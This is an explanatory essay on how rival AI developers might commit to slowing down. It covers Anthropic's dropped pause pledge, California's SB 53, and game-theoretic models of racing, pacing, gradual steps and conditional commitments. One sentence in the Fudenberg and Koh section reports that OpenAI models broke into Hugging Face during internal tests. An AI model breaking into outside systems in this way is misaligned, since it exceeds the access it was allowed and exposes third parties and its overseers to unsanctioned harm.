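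Contracts have the weakness Schelling identified in the house buyer's bet, which is that the other party can agree to cancel. A customer waiting for a better model would probably be happy to release the developer from a promise to delay it. An auditor that depends on the developer's fees might also agree to new terms. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident would have more reason to refuse. If a contract is private, the developer could also abandon it without much harm to its reputation.

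Governance rules can also be undone. A company could give its independent directors a veto over training past a safety threshold, but its investors might be able to replace directors who used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the power to stop a project is only "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. Similarly, a limit on hardware is not much harder to undo than a published policy if the developer or a friendly supplier holds the key.

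### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example of a commitment that its author could amend. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. As PC Gamer quotes it, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

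Anthropic could revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) whenever it chose, and it had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The document lists three updates before February 2026. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but they show how quickly the text could change.

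Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic instead promised to publish plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and to release risk reports every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The new policy also provides for outside review of risk reports. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) describes the decision to continue development as now at the company's discretion.

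In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that commitments by one company alone no longer made sense in these conditions. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, according to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026).

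The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will release models when it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. He says the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. But he credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

Anthropic changed its policy publicly, so it withdrew from a commitment rather than secretly violating it. Reporters noticed within days. The company must have expected criticism, and evidently preferred that to keeping a pledge it might one day have to act on.

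Anthropic's reasons, like the employees' statement on pacing, fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In an assurance game, a pledge that Anthropic could not drop might have persuaded its rivals to match it. But the rivals knew Anthropic could drop this pledge, so their response is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a firmer one.

Anthropic has also made commitments that push it towards faster growth, and these are probably much harder to undo. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that the company's agreements for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. Many include obligations years into the future. A long pause in training could leave Anthropic paying for computing power it could not fully use, whereas amending its safety policy mainly lost it some goodwill.

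### When a law makes the commitment

A law could raise the cost of breaking a safety framework. According to Zvi, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both adopted the idea that developers should have such frameworks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not prevent a developer from weakening its safety framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge. It makes violating a published framework riskier, but a developer can still easily drop a commitment by revising the framework. A $1 million penalty is small for a company that signs computing agreements worth billions, so the publicity and the investigation might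 matter more than the fine.

A law can instead set minimum safeguards, so that developers cannot lower them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a theoretical model of a developer that builds general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each invests in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either or both. The two companies are partners in a supply chain rather than rivals.

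A simplified example that considers only safety shows how a weak rule can backfire. Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally, and adding $x$ points costs a company $x^2/40$ million. With no rule, each company adds 10 points and earns $7.5 million.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
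| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Final product must reach 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| Developer must reach 20, final product 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | $10 million | $10 million |

When the law requires 18 points from the specialist alone, the general-purpose developer adds nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than it was without a rule. Laufer and colleagues find that this can happen only when the required level is no higher than the companies would have reached without regulation. They prove that such rules exist for a broad class of cost functions. A rule that covers only the general-purpose developer never has this effect.

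In the example, strong requirements for both companies double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits. Without the requirements, neither company would invest more because it would pay the full cost and get only half the revenue. The law assures each company that the other will contribute too, which neither could credibly promise by itself. Laufer and colleagues therefore say that regulation can work as a commitment device.

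That part of the argument applies fairly directly to rival developers in a prisoner's dilemma. They might lobby for a rule that restricts them all, even though each would resist a rule that applied only to itself. The backfiring result is harder to apply, because it depends on one company finishing another's work. A rule could backfire in a similar way if a developer that shares its safety tools stopped maintaining them once the law required its rivals to have their own.

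### If the threshold is wrong

The main objection to making commitments hard to reverse is that developers do not know where the safety threshold should be. A permanent rule could stop harmless work for years, or allow training that later turns out to be dangerous. According to Zvi, Anthropic's policy did not produce consensus on how risky particular models were, and the uncertainty was especially large in biology.

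A review date lets developers correct mistakes, but it also gives them a chance to abandon the rule. Suppose the right level of strictness is either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability, and everyone will learn which after a year. Let the harm from a wrong level be the square of the error. The best permanent rule is 0.6, which causes a harm of 0.04 either way. A review in a year could reduce this to zero. But if developers used the review to drop the rule, so that strictness fell to 0, the expected harm would be 0.40. After the first year, the reviewable rule is better only if the chance of their dropping it is below 10 percent. That threshold would be lower if too weak a rule could lead to a catastrophe.

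The risk that a developer will use a review to escape a shared safety standard depends partly on what happens if the members cannot agree at the review. If the standard then lapses, any member can end it by refusing to renew. If it stays in force until the members agree on a change, a developer cannot escape it that way.

Another option is to let members tighten the standard but not loosen it. In the example, they could start at 0.4 and move to 0.8 if they learned they needed to. This removes the risk that they will abandon the rule, but the standard may be too weak for the first year. Members would also hesitate to start any higher, since they could not undo a mistake. They might start higher if loosening were possible but difficult, for example if it required the approval of outside assessors.

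A commitment would also be harder to reverse if the shared standard required several months' notice before any member loosened its safeguards or left. SB 53, by contrast, allows a developer to publish a change to its framework after making it. Notice would give rivals time to prepare, so a developer that left would soon face competitors that had also stopped holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could expect a payoff of about 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by staying. Members could tighten their safeguards without notice, because rivals would have nothing to prepare for.

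## Can rivals hold back without a binding agreement?

Developers that cannot bind themselves might still hold back if each expects its rivals to speed up as soon as it does. How well this works depends on how dangerous racing is and how quickly rivals notice a change of speed. It cannot work in a model where developers choose only once.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that kind. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. A team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, and it has no later chance to reward that rival for being careful.

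### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two developers each choose a speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. The safe capability level rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1, so a developer that stays at full speed will eventually exceed it. Once the more capable model passes that level, disaster can strike, at hazard rate $\lambda$. As before, $\alpha$ measures how much a developer's profit rises with its own capability, and $\beta$ measures how much it falls with its rival's.

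Fudenberg and Koh compare two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both developers go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, developers with equal capabilities race until they reach the safe capability level, then advance at speed $g$, the rate at which the safe level rises. If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up. If one developer is behind the other, it races until they are even. In the meantime, the leader does whatever is best for itself, which often means waiting.

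Suppose the developers start level, exactly at the safe capability level, and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace, their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ a year. With a discount rate of $r$, this is worth

$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

times a developer's current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate of $\alpha-\beta$, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate:

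$$R=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

$$\lambda \;\ge\; (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right side is the profit growth that both developers give up by pacing. If $g$ is 0.5 and $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.3, joint pacing is better once the hazard reaches 0.15 a year, or about a 14 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing. The discount rate cancels out, so the developers' patience does not affect this threshold. It would if the hazard rose as the developers got further ahead of safety, because patient developers care more about the worse risks that come later.

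### Three regions

This comparison is between both developers racing and both pacing. Neither developer can choose between those outcomes alone, so the comparison does not show which is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh mostly look for Markov perfect equilibria, where each developer's strategy depends only on current capabilities and the safe capability level, and is a best response to the other's strategy from every starting position.

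Suppose both developers are pacing and A starts racing. B sees this at once and races too, so A never builds a real lead and gets the payoff from joint racing. If pacing is worth more than that, A has no reason to start. If it is worth less, no promise or threat from B can keep A pacing, because by racing A faces the same risk as under joint racing and earns at least as much, whatever B does. So 0.15 is also the lowest hazard at which permanent pacing can be an equilibrium.

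But racing can remain an equilibrium at higher hazards. If both developers slow down, each loses only $\alpha-\beta$ per unit of capability. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full $\alpha$, and will do this only if the hazard is above $(1-g)\alpha$. A developer that is level with its rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down alone, because the rival takes the lead and keeps racing.

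The table uses $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.2$, $g=0.5$ and $r=0.4$, which put the two cutoffs at 0.15 and 0.25. The discount rate is high because it must exceed $\alpha-\beta$ in this model. The values in the table are multiples of current annual profit.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.20 | 4 | 3.33 | Racing and pacing |
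| 0.30 | 4 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.10, the developers would not want a binding agreement even if one were available. Racing for ten years would carry a 63 percent chance of disaster, but each developer would still prefer to race because it counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about harm to others.

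The middle region, where both profiles are equilibria, is $(1-g)\beta$ wide. The more a developer's progress hurts its rival, the wider the range of hazards at which two developers who would both prefer to pace could get stuck racing. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If $g$ rose to 0.8, they would fall to 0.06 and 0.10. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

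Even under the pacing profile, developers do not always pause. If they are already far above the safe capability level, a pause means a long wait during which the risk continues. In the example with a hazard of 0.20, they would wait up to about seven months for safety to catch up, and would race on if it needed longer. With a hazard of 0.30, they would wait up to 15 months. If developers start talking too late, therefore, none of them may want to pause.

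### When rivals cannot see inside

Developers often have unreleased models, so a rival may not see a change of speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of $L$ years between building a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models earn money, create risk and are visible to the rival. A developer that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead once both are racing.

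With a constant hazard of 0.20 and the other numbers unchanged, their formula for the value of cheating becomes

$$B(L)=5-\tfrac{5}{3}\,e^{-0.2L}$$

With no lag, cheating is worth 3.33, the same as joint racing. If the rival never found out, it would be worth 5. Pacing is worth 4, so cheating is the better choice once the lag exceeds about 2.6 years. A lag that long turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would gain by cheating even though both prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

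The lag developers can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.16, just above the lower cutoff, they can tolerate only about five months. At 0.25 or more, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because a developer would not gain from cheating even if it stayed secret forever. Racing also remains possible at every hazard in this version, because Fudenberg and Koh use the weaker test of Nash equilibrium, which covers only play from a level start, where slowing down alone achieves nothing.

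If real lags last months, they would matter mainly when racing is only slightly worse than pacing. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exact numbers come from invented inputs. The assumption that only deployed models create risk also looks doubtful after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. If hidden models are dangerous too, a cheating developer faces the danger before it earns anything. That should deter it somewhat, but its rivals and the public are also exposed.

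Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to evaluators who work inside the company. This would shorten the lag without requiring anyone to commit to a speed. They think their model might also apply to the United States and China, where checking would probably be harder.

### When stopping is permanent

A developer that pauses in this model can start again the next day. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier companion paper, considers two developers that can only stop for good, perhaps because a pause would break up their research teams. Each develops its technology at full speed until it stops, then keeps earning from what it has built. Risk comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends once both have stopped.

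If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if it thought its rival's capability would stay frozen. A developer at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. The same argument applies to more than two developers. The developers also never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

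Competition can still lead developers to advance a long way before stopping. In one example, each developer's income is a share of a prize that grows with its own capability. The formulas give a stopping point equivalent to about 1.0 years of full-speed work if the shares are always equal, and between 1.9 and 3.5 years if the more capable developer gets a larger share.

Slow news makes things worse. Each developer would like both to stop but would rather stop second, so they may both hold out past the ceiling in what economists call a war of attrition. If news is slow enough, they may never stop. With a constant hazard above $\alpha$, racing forever is an equilibrium if the rate at which news arrives is below

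$$\bar\omega=\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}$$

With $r=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and a hazard of 1 a year, this is one fifteenth, so news would have to take 15 years on average. Such a high hazard gives developers a strong reason to stop. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the average delay would be seven years.

Doubts about the rival's willingness to stop are more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a developer may face a rival that will never stop, whatever the danger. With the same numbers, a hazard of 1 and news that takes two years on average, both developers race forever if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. At 50 percent, the chance that two willing developers race forever is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds are low because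 the hazard is high. At a hazard of 0.6, both race forever if each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below about 38 percent.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can even do harm when trust is low. Suppose each developer thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. They can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years, but not if it takes one year, because the wait is then short enough that each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes possible again once news takes less than about seven months, because a developer that goes first can expect a quick response. Improving monitoring therefore helps most if the improvement is large or if developers already have some trust in each other.

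### A race for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In his model, each developer devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research until its AI surpasses human experts in every field. Reaching that point earlier raises the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them have.

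Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule, the reduction only has to match the monthly discount rate $r$. A developer racing against others requires

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the total commercial value at stake. The first term is $Nr$ instead of $r$ because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard it adds. The second term is the value of taking the prize from its rivals.

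The main calibration has three developers, with $r$ at 0.25 percent a month, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A racing developer will delay only if each month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 under a common rule. It devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule, the share of computing power spent on capability research falls to 0.06 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

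However, the 50 and 75 percent figures are inputs. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, and took the 75 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario. With an alternative input of 25 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, a smaller but still large gap.

Adding developers makes each one race harder.

| Developers | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
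|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent | 53 percent |
| 3 | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 4 or 5 | 95 percent | 81 percent |

These results assume that if each developer spends the same share on research, the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, each may race less hard as the number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples, which have up to five developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical number of competitors, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

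If one of Gan's three developers slows to the 0.06 percent level alone, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as a common rule would achieve. But if one developer slows only slightly, its rivals don't change speed in the main calibration, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

A shared standard that requires more safety work but sets no limit on speed would also lose some of its benefit. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the developers increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk still falls, but only to about 54 percent.

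Publication would have a stronger effect. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would want the same pace as under a common rule. But Gan points out that in practice developers publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### Why the models disagree

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again, but Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can hold without a binding agreement. The results differ mainly because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole race, so nobody can respond when a rival breaks the pledge. This is like a lag that never ends. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.20, such a lag would make cheating worth 5 and pacing worth 4, so even Fudenberg and Koh's developers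 would cheat. Gan acknowledges that letting developers respond to each other could change his results.

Being able to respond to rivals also changes the value of information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so learning about a rival can only affect how hard they race. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing developers use information to notice a breach and respond, so having more of it helps. Faster news causes a problem in *Racing to Ruin* because stopping is permanent. A developer that stops because it trusted the wrong rival can never start again, so waiting for proof is worthwhile.

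The models differ on one-sided restraint because they rest on different assumptions about risk. Gan adds up the hazard from every developer, so one that slows down lowers the total even if its rivals don't slow down. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, risk depends only on the leader, so when developers start level, one that slows down doesn't reduce the risk unless its rival does too.

Real developers can change speed during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for anything rivals can see, such as a product release. Gan's may better fit a secret training run that finishes before anyone notices. His model also has the advantage of covering more than two developers. With five, it would be harder for each to know which rival it was responding to, and one that doubted the danger could set off a race among all five.

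### What talks could add

In the middle region, each developer would keep to the safe pace if it expected the other to, so they need to share that expectation but do not need an enforceable contract. A public agreement with a date and a safety threshold might be enough, even with no penalties.

The agreement could include a threat that both developers will race forever if either breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat is credible in the middle region, since each developer's best response to a racing rival is to race. The threat could deter less if the developers can talk again after a breach. Both would still prefer pacing to racing, so one might cheat in the hope of being forgiven. The agreement could discourage this by requiring a developer that cheats to wait until the other catches up.

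Talks matter more when one developer is ahead. Suppose the leader is at the safe capability level, the follower is half a year of full-speed work behind, the hazard is 0.20, and the other numbers are as before. The values below are multiples of each developer's own current annual profit.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Both pace and the gap stays the same | 4 | 4 |
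| The follower catches up, then both pace | 3.66 | 5 |

Both developers would do better under either agreement than by racing, but the leader wants to keep its lead and the follower wants to close the gap. Alternating offers could settle this disagreement, perhaps with the follower closing part of the gap. Without talks, the follower catches up completely under the pacing profile. A leader more than about 15 months ahead would rather race than allow that, though it would still gain from an agreement that preserved its lead. The threat of a race should be able to hold the follower to such an agreement, provided the leader can see what the follower is doing.

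The leader also has to believe that the follower will stop once it catches up. If the follower keeps racing instead, slowing down leaves the leader with about 3.19, slightly less than the 3.33 from racing throughout. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that the follower will stop. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh that uses different numbers, a leader that misjudges its rival in this way loses only about 1.5 percent. When the loss is this small, even an unenforceable promise could persuade the leader to slow down.

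The agreement that developers like best may not be the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh find that under some conditions in the middle region, both developers can earn more by taking turns developing past the safe capability level than by pacing. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own will follow. The public would bear the risk of both turns without sharing in the extra profits, so an agreement may be unsafe even if every developer keeps it.

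## Do gradual or conditional commitments help?

A developer that restrains itself before its rivals do risks having none of them follow. It can limit the damage by moving in small steps, or by promising restraint only if the others promise it too. Small steps can work without enforcement. Conditional promises can achieve more, but something has to hold the developers to them.

### Small steps

In the two-developer version of the safety example, each developer receives the total safety effort minus half the square of its own effort. Acting independently, each makes an effort of 1 and gets 1.5 a round. If both make an effort of 2, each gets 2. If A goes straight to 2 while B stays at 1, A gets 1, a loss of 0.5. But if A goes to 1.4 and B doesn't follow, A gets 1.42, a loss of 0.08.

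The size of a step matters most when a developer can't take it back. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) gives the example of disarmament, where a country that destroys complex weapons may struggle to rebuild them. Similarly, a developer that publishes its safety research can't take that knowledge back from its rivals.

In their model, two players can raise their level of cooperation in any round but never lower it. This stops them from cheating by cutting back, but also from punishing a cheat that way. If A and B could lower their efforts, they could go straight to an effort of 2 with any discount factor above one half. A developer that stayed at 1 would get 2.5 for one round, then 1.5 after its rival dropped back to 1. When efforts cannot fall, the rival stays at 2 and the cheat gets 2.5 in every round, so neither developer will go straight to 2.

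A can punish B only by refusing to go any further, so each step has to come with the prospect of another. The table shows the best path that two equally placed developers can sustain with a discount factor of 0.8.

| Round | Effort by each developer | Payoff to each in that round |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
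| 20 | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| Limit, never reached | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Full cooperation | 2 | 2.00 |

Effort rises for ever but never gets past 1.8. To see why, let $c_t$ be each developer's effort above 1 in round $t$. On the best path,

$$\delta\,(c_{t+1}-c_t)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_t^2-c_{t-1}^2\right)$$

The left side is the value to a developer of its rival's next step, which comes one round later. The right side is how much the developer's own latest step reduces its payoff per round. A small step reduces that payoff by about $c$ times the step's size, and the rival's reply is worth $\delta$ times the reply's size. Once $c$ is above $\delta$, each reply has to be bigger than the step before it, and the efforts would soon overshoot the level that is best for both. So the path stops at $c=\delta$, which is 0.8 here.

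Lockwood and Thomas prove that cooperation stops short in this way whenever payoffs change smoothly, no matter how patient the players are. Near full cooperation, each player gains almost nothing from a further joint step but still saves a good deal by skipping its own.

The developers themselves lose fairly little. With later rounds discounted, each averages 1.9 a round over the whole path, or 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperating. A discount factor of 0.95 would raise that share to 95 percent. Shorter rounds have the same effect as more patience, so frequent small steps are better than rare large ones, provided each developer can see what the other has done.

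### When half a safeguard is worth little

The example assumes that every bit of effort does some good. Lockwood and Thomas also consider a case where a player gets a large extra benefit only once the other cooperates fully. The players never reach full cooperation, because no later step would reward the last one. In their example, even very patient players average 0.5 a round, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation. If safeguards can't contain a dangerous model until they are complete, developers that adopt them gradually could have the same problem. Gradualism looks better suited to sharing safety research.

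Joint projects can fail for a related reason. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) model partners who take turns paying towards a project and can't recover what they have paid. They find that some worthwhile projects are never finished. Suppose a testing facility costs $12 million and would be worth $8 million to each of two developers. It is worth building because its combined value is $16 million, but neither developer would pay for it alone. According to Lockwood and Thomas's description of the model, neither would contribute anything. A developer's payment mainly reduces what the other still has to pay, and gives the first developer no way to make the other contribute.

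Whether gradual payments help depends partly on how much developers value future benefits. Lockwood and Thomas model projects in which two partners pay at the same time and each dollar brings some benefit immediately. Suppose two developers are funding a shared facility, each dollar is worth 60 cents to each of them, and the discount factor is 0.8. Each can start by paying a sixth of its share, then pay five sixths of its previous payment in every later round. After ten rounds, they have paid for 84 percent of the facility. If the discount factor is below two thirds, neither pays anything.

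Admati and Perry contrast their model with a "subscription game", in which partners make pledges but owe nothing until the pledges cover the full cost. The outcome of this game is efficient. If both developers pledge $6 million towards the facility, each gains $2 million, and a developer that withholds its pledge gets no facility. Neither partner has to go first or move slowly, because neither pays unless the other has pledged enough.

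Another reason to start small comes from research on trade agreements. Chisik (1998) models countries that lower tariffs gradually. As they specialise and build up capacity useful only for trading with each other, they have more to lose if the relationship breaks down, so they can sustain lower tariffs. Irreversible investment makes punishment stronger here, whereas in Lockwood and Thomas's model it removes the main punishment. Developers that came to rely on a shared testing facility might likewise become more willing to accept a strict standard. A developer that could easily copy the facility would have less reason to accept one.

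### "I will if you will"

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each developer gets 3 if both keep the rule and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 0. If A promised unconditionally to keep the rule, B would still do better by breaking it, getting 4 instead of 3.

Suppose A instead promises to keep the rule if B makes the same promise, and to break it otherwise. B now gets 3 by making the promise and 2 by refusing. B can no longer get 4 by breaking the rule while A keeps it. A also avoids getting 0, so it can safely make its promise before it knows what B will do.

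Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, turn this into a three-stage procedure for AI agents. Each agent proposes what it will do, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds them only if everyone commits. They prove that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and the best one for both players. But there are other equilibria. If each player expects the other to decline, its own answer makes no difference, so they could both decline. The procedure therefore makes it safe for developers to commit but doesn't guarantee that they will.

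Badly worded conditions can also fail to determine the outcome. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out that if both players promise to match whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. Some promises can't be kept together under any outcome, such as when two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50.

Their solution is to make each promise depend on the other's promise instead of the other's conduct. They illustrate it with a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. The lawyers know each other's types, so the outcome is certain. If the spouses face a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and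 when both do it, they cooperate.

Kalai and colleagues then prove a much more general result for two-player games. Any outcome, or lottery over outcomes, can be an equilibrium under some pair of voluntary conditional commitments if it gives both players at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent. Economists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

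In the prisoner's dilemma here, each developer can guarantee itself a payoff of 2. Conditional commitments can therefore support full cooperation, both developers breaking the rule, or a lopsided deal in which B always keeps the rule and A breaks it a third of the time, giving A 3.33 and B 2. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but the developers would still have to bargain over which deal they get. Kalai and colleagues also say that their commitments are mathematical constructs that may not exist in real life. Developers would need a contract, a law or something else to make their promises binding.

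Developers would also need to know what a conditional commitment required of them. A developer might agree to hold back if its rival's unreleased model is no more advanced than its own, but the rival may not want to reveal how advanced it is. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to private information by letting players make conditional commitments to reveal what they know. It gives conditions under which players can then reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. In practice, two developers might have an evaluator exchange their test results simultaneously, and only if both had submitted them.

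### A clause that needs everyone

With more than two developers, the usual conditional commitment is a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only if enough parties join. In the safety example with five developers, each gets 12.5 if all sign and 4.5 if there is no agreement. If the agreement takes effect only when all five sign, a developer that refuses gets 4.5 instead of 12.5, so all five have good reason to sign.

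A lower minimum brings in fewer developers. If the clause requires only three or four signatures, exactly that many developers sign. Each signatory stays because the whole agreement would collapse if it withdrew. The clause gives other developers no reason to join, because they know the agreement will survive without them.

Suppose one developer refuses even though the clause requires all five to sign. The other four get 4.5 each if they let the agreement lapse and 9 each if they waive the clause, so they would rather waive it. The refuser then gets 16.5, more than the 12.5 it would have got by signing. If it expects a waiver, it will refuse, so the clause works only if the others cannot waive it.

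This is hard to arrange because even if the four developers can't waive the clause, they could sign a new agreement without it. To prevent that, they would have to commit in advance not to cooperate on safety without the fifth developer. A developer would probably struggle to defend that position in public after the fifth had refused.

However, the four might not stay together. If they were free to leave the new agreement, one more would leave, as in the earlier example, and the original refuser would wish it had signed. With six developers, the remaining five can expect to stay together if they are patient, so a firm clause is more important in that case.

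A firm clause also gives every developer a veto, including one that would never sign on any terms. Suppose four developers are sure to sign, and the fifth won't sign without the clause and might not sign with it. With the clause, the four get 12.5 each if the fifth signs and 4.5 each if it doesn't. Without the clause, they get 9 each. They should insist on the clause only if they think it has more than a 56 percent chance of bringing in the fifth. A clause that required only the developers whose participation mattered most might be better than one that required everybody, especially if a holdout was too far behind to be dangerous.

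### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps, moving from individual companies to global coordination. First, Amodei asks each leading developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

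Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require other developers to match it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

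An unconditional promise made sense here because Anthropic would have lost little if nobody had followed. Evaluators take up staff time and may learn trade secrets, but a developer can let them in without slowing its training. For the same reason, OpenAI's pledge is only weak evidence that it would match a step that required a bigger sacrifice. A limit on speed would be much closer to the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that holds back alone does worst.

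Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals also copy each other's safety measures to compete for recruits. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer can gain by going first even when its rivals make no promises. This probably works better for practices that researchers admire than for a long delay that makes the company lose its lead.

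The promise was also vague about how much access "employee-like" included. By mid-October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings. METR could publicly question a redaction. Two other tiers of access were more limited, and evaluators in the lowest tier needed approval to publish.

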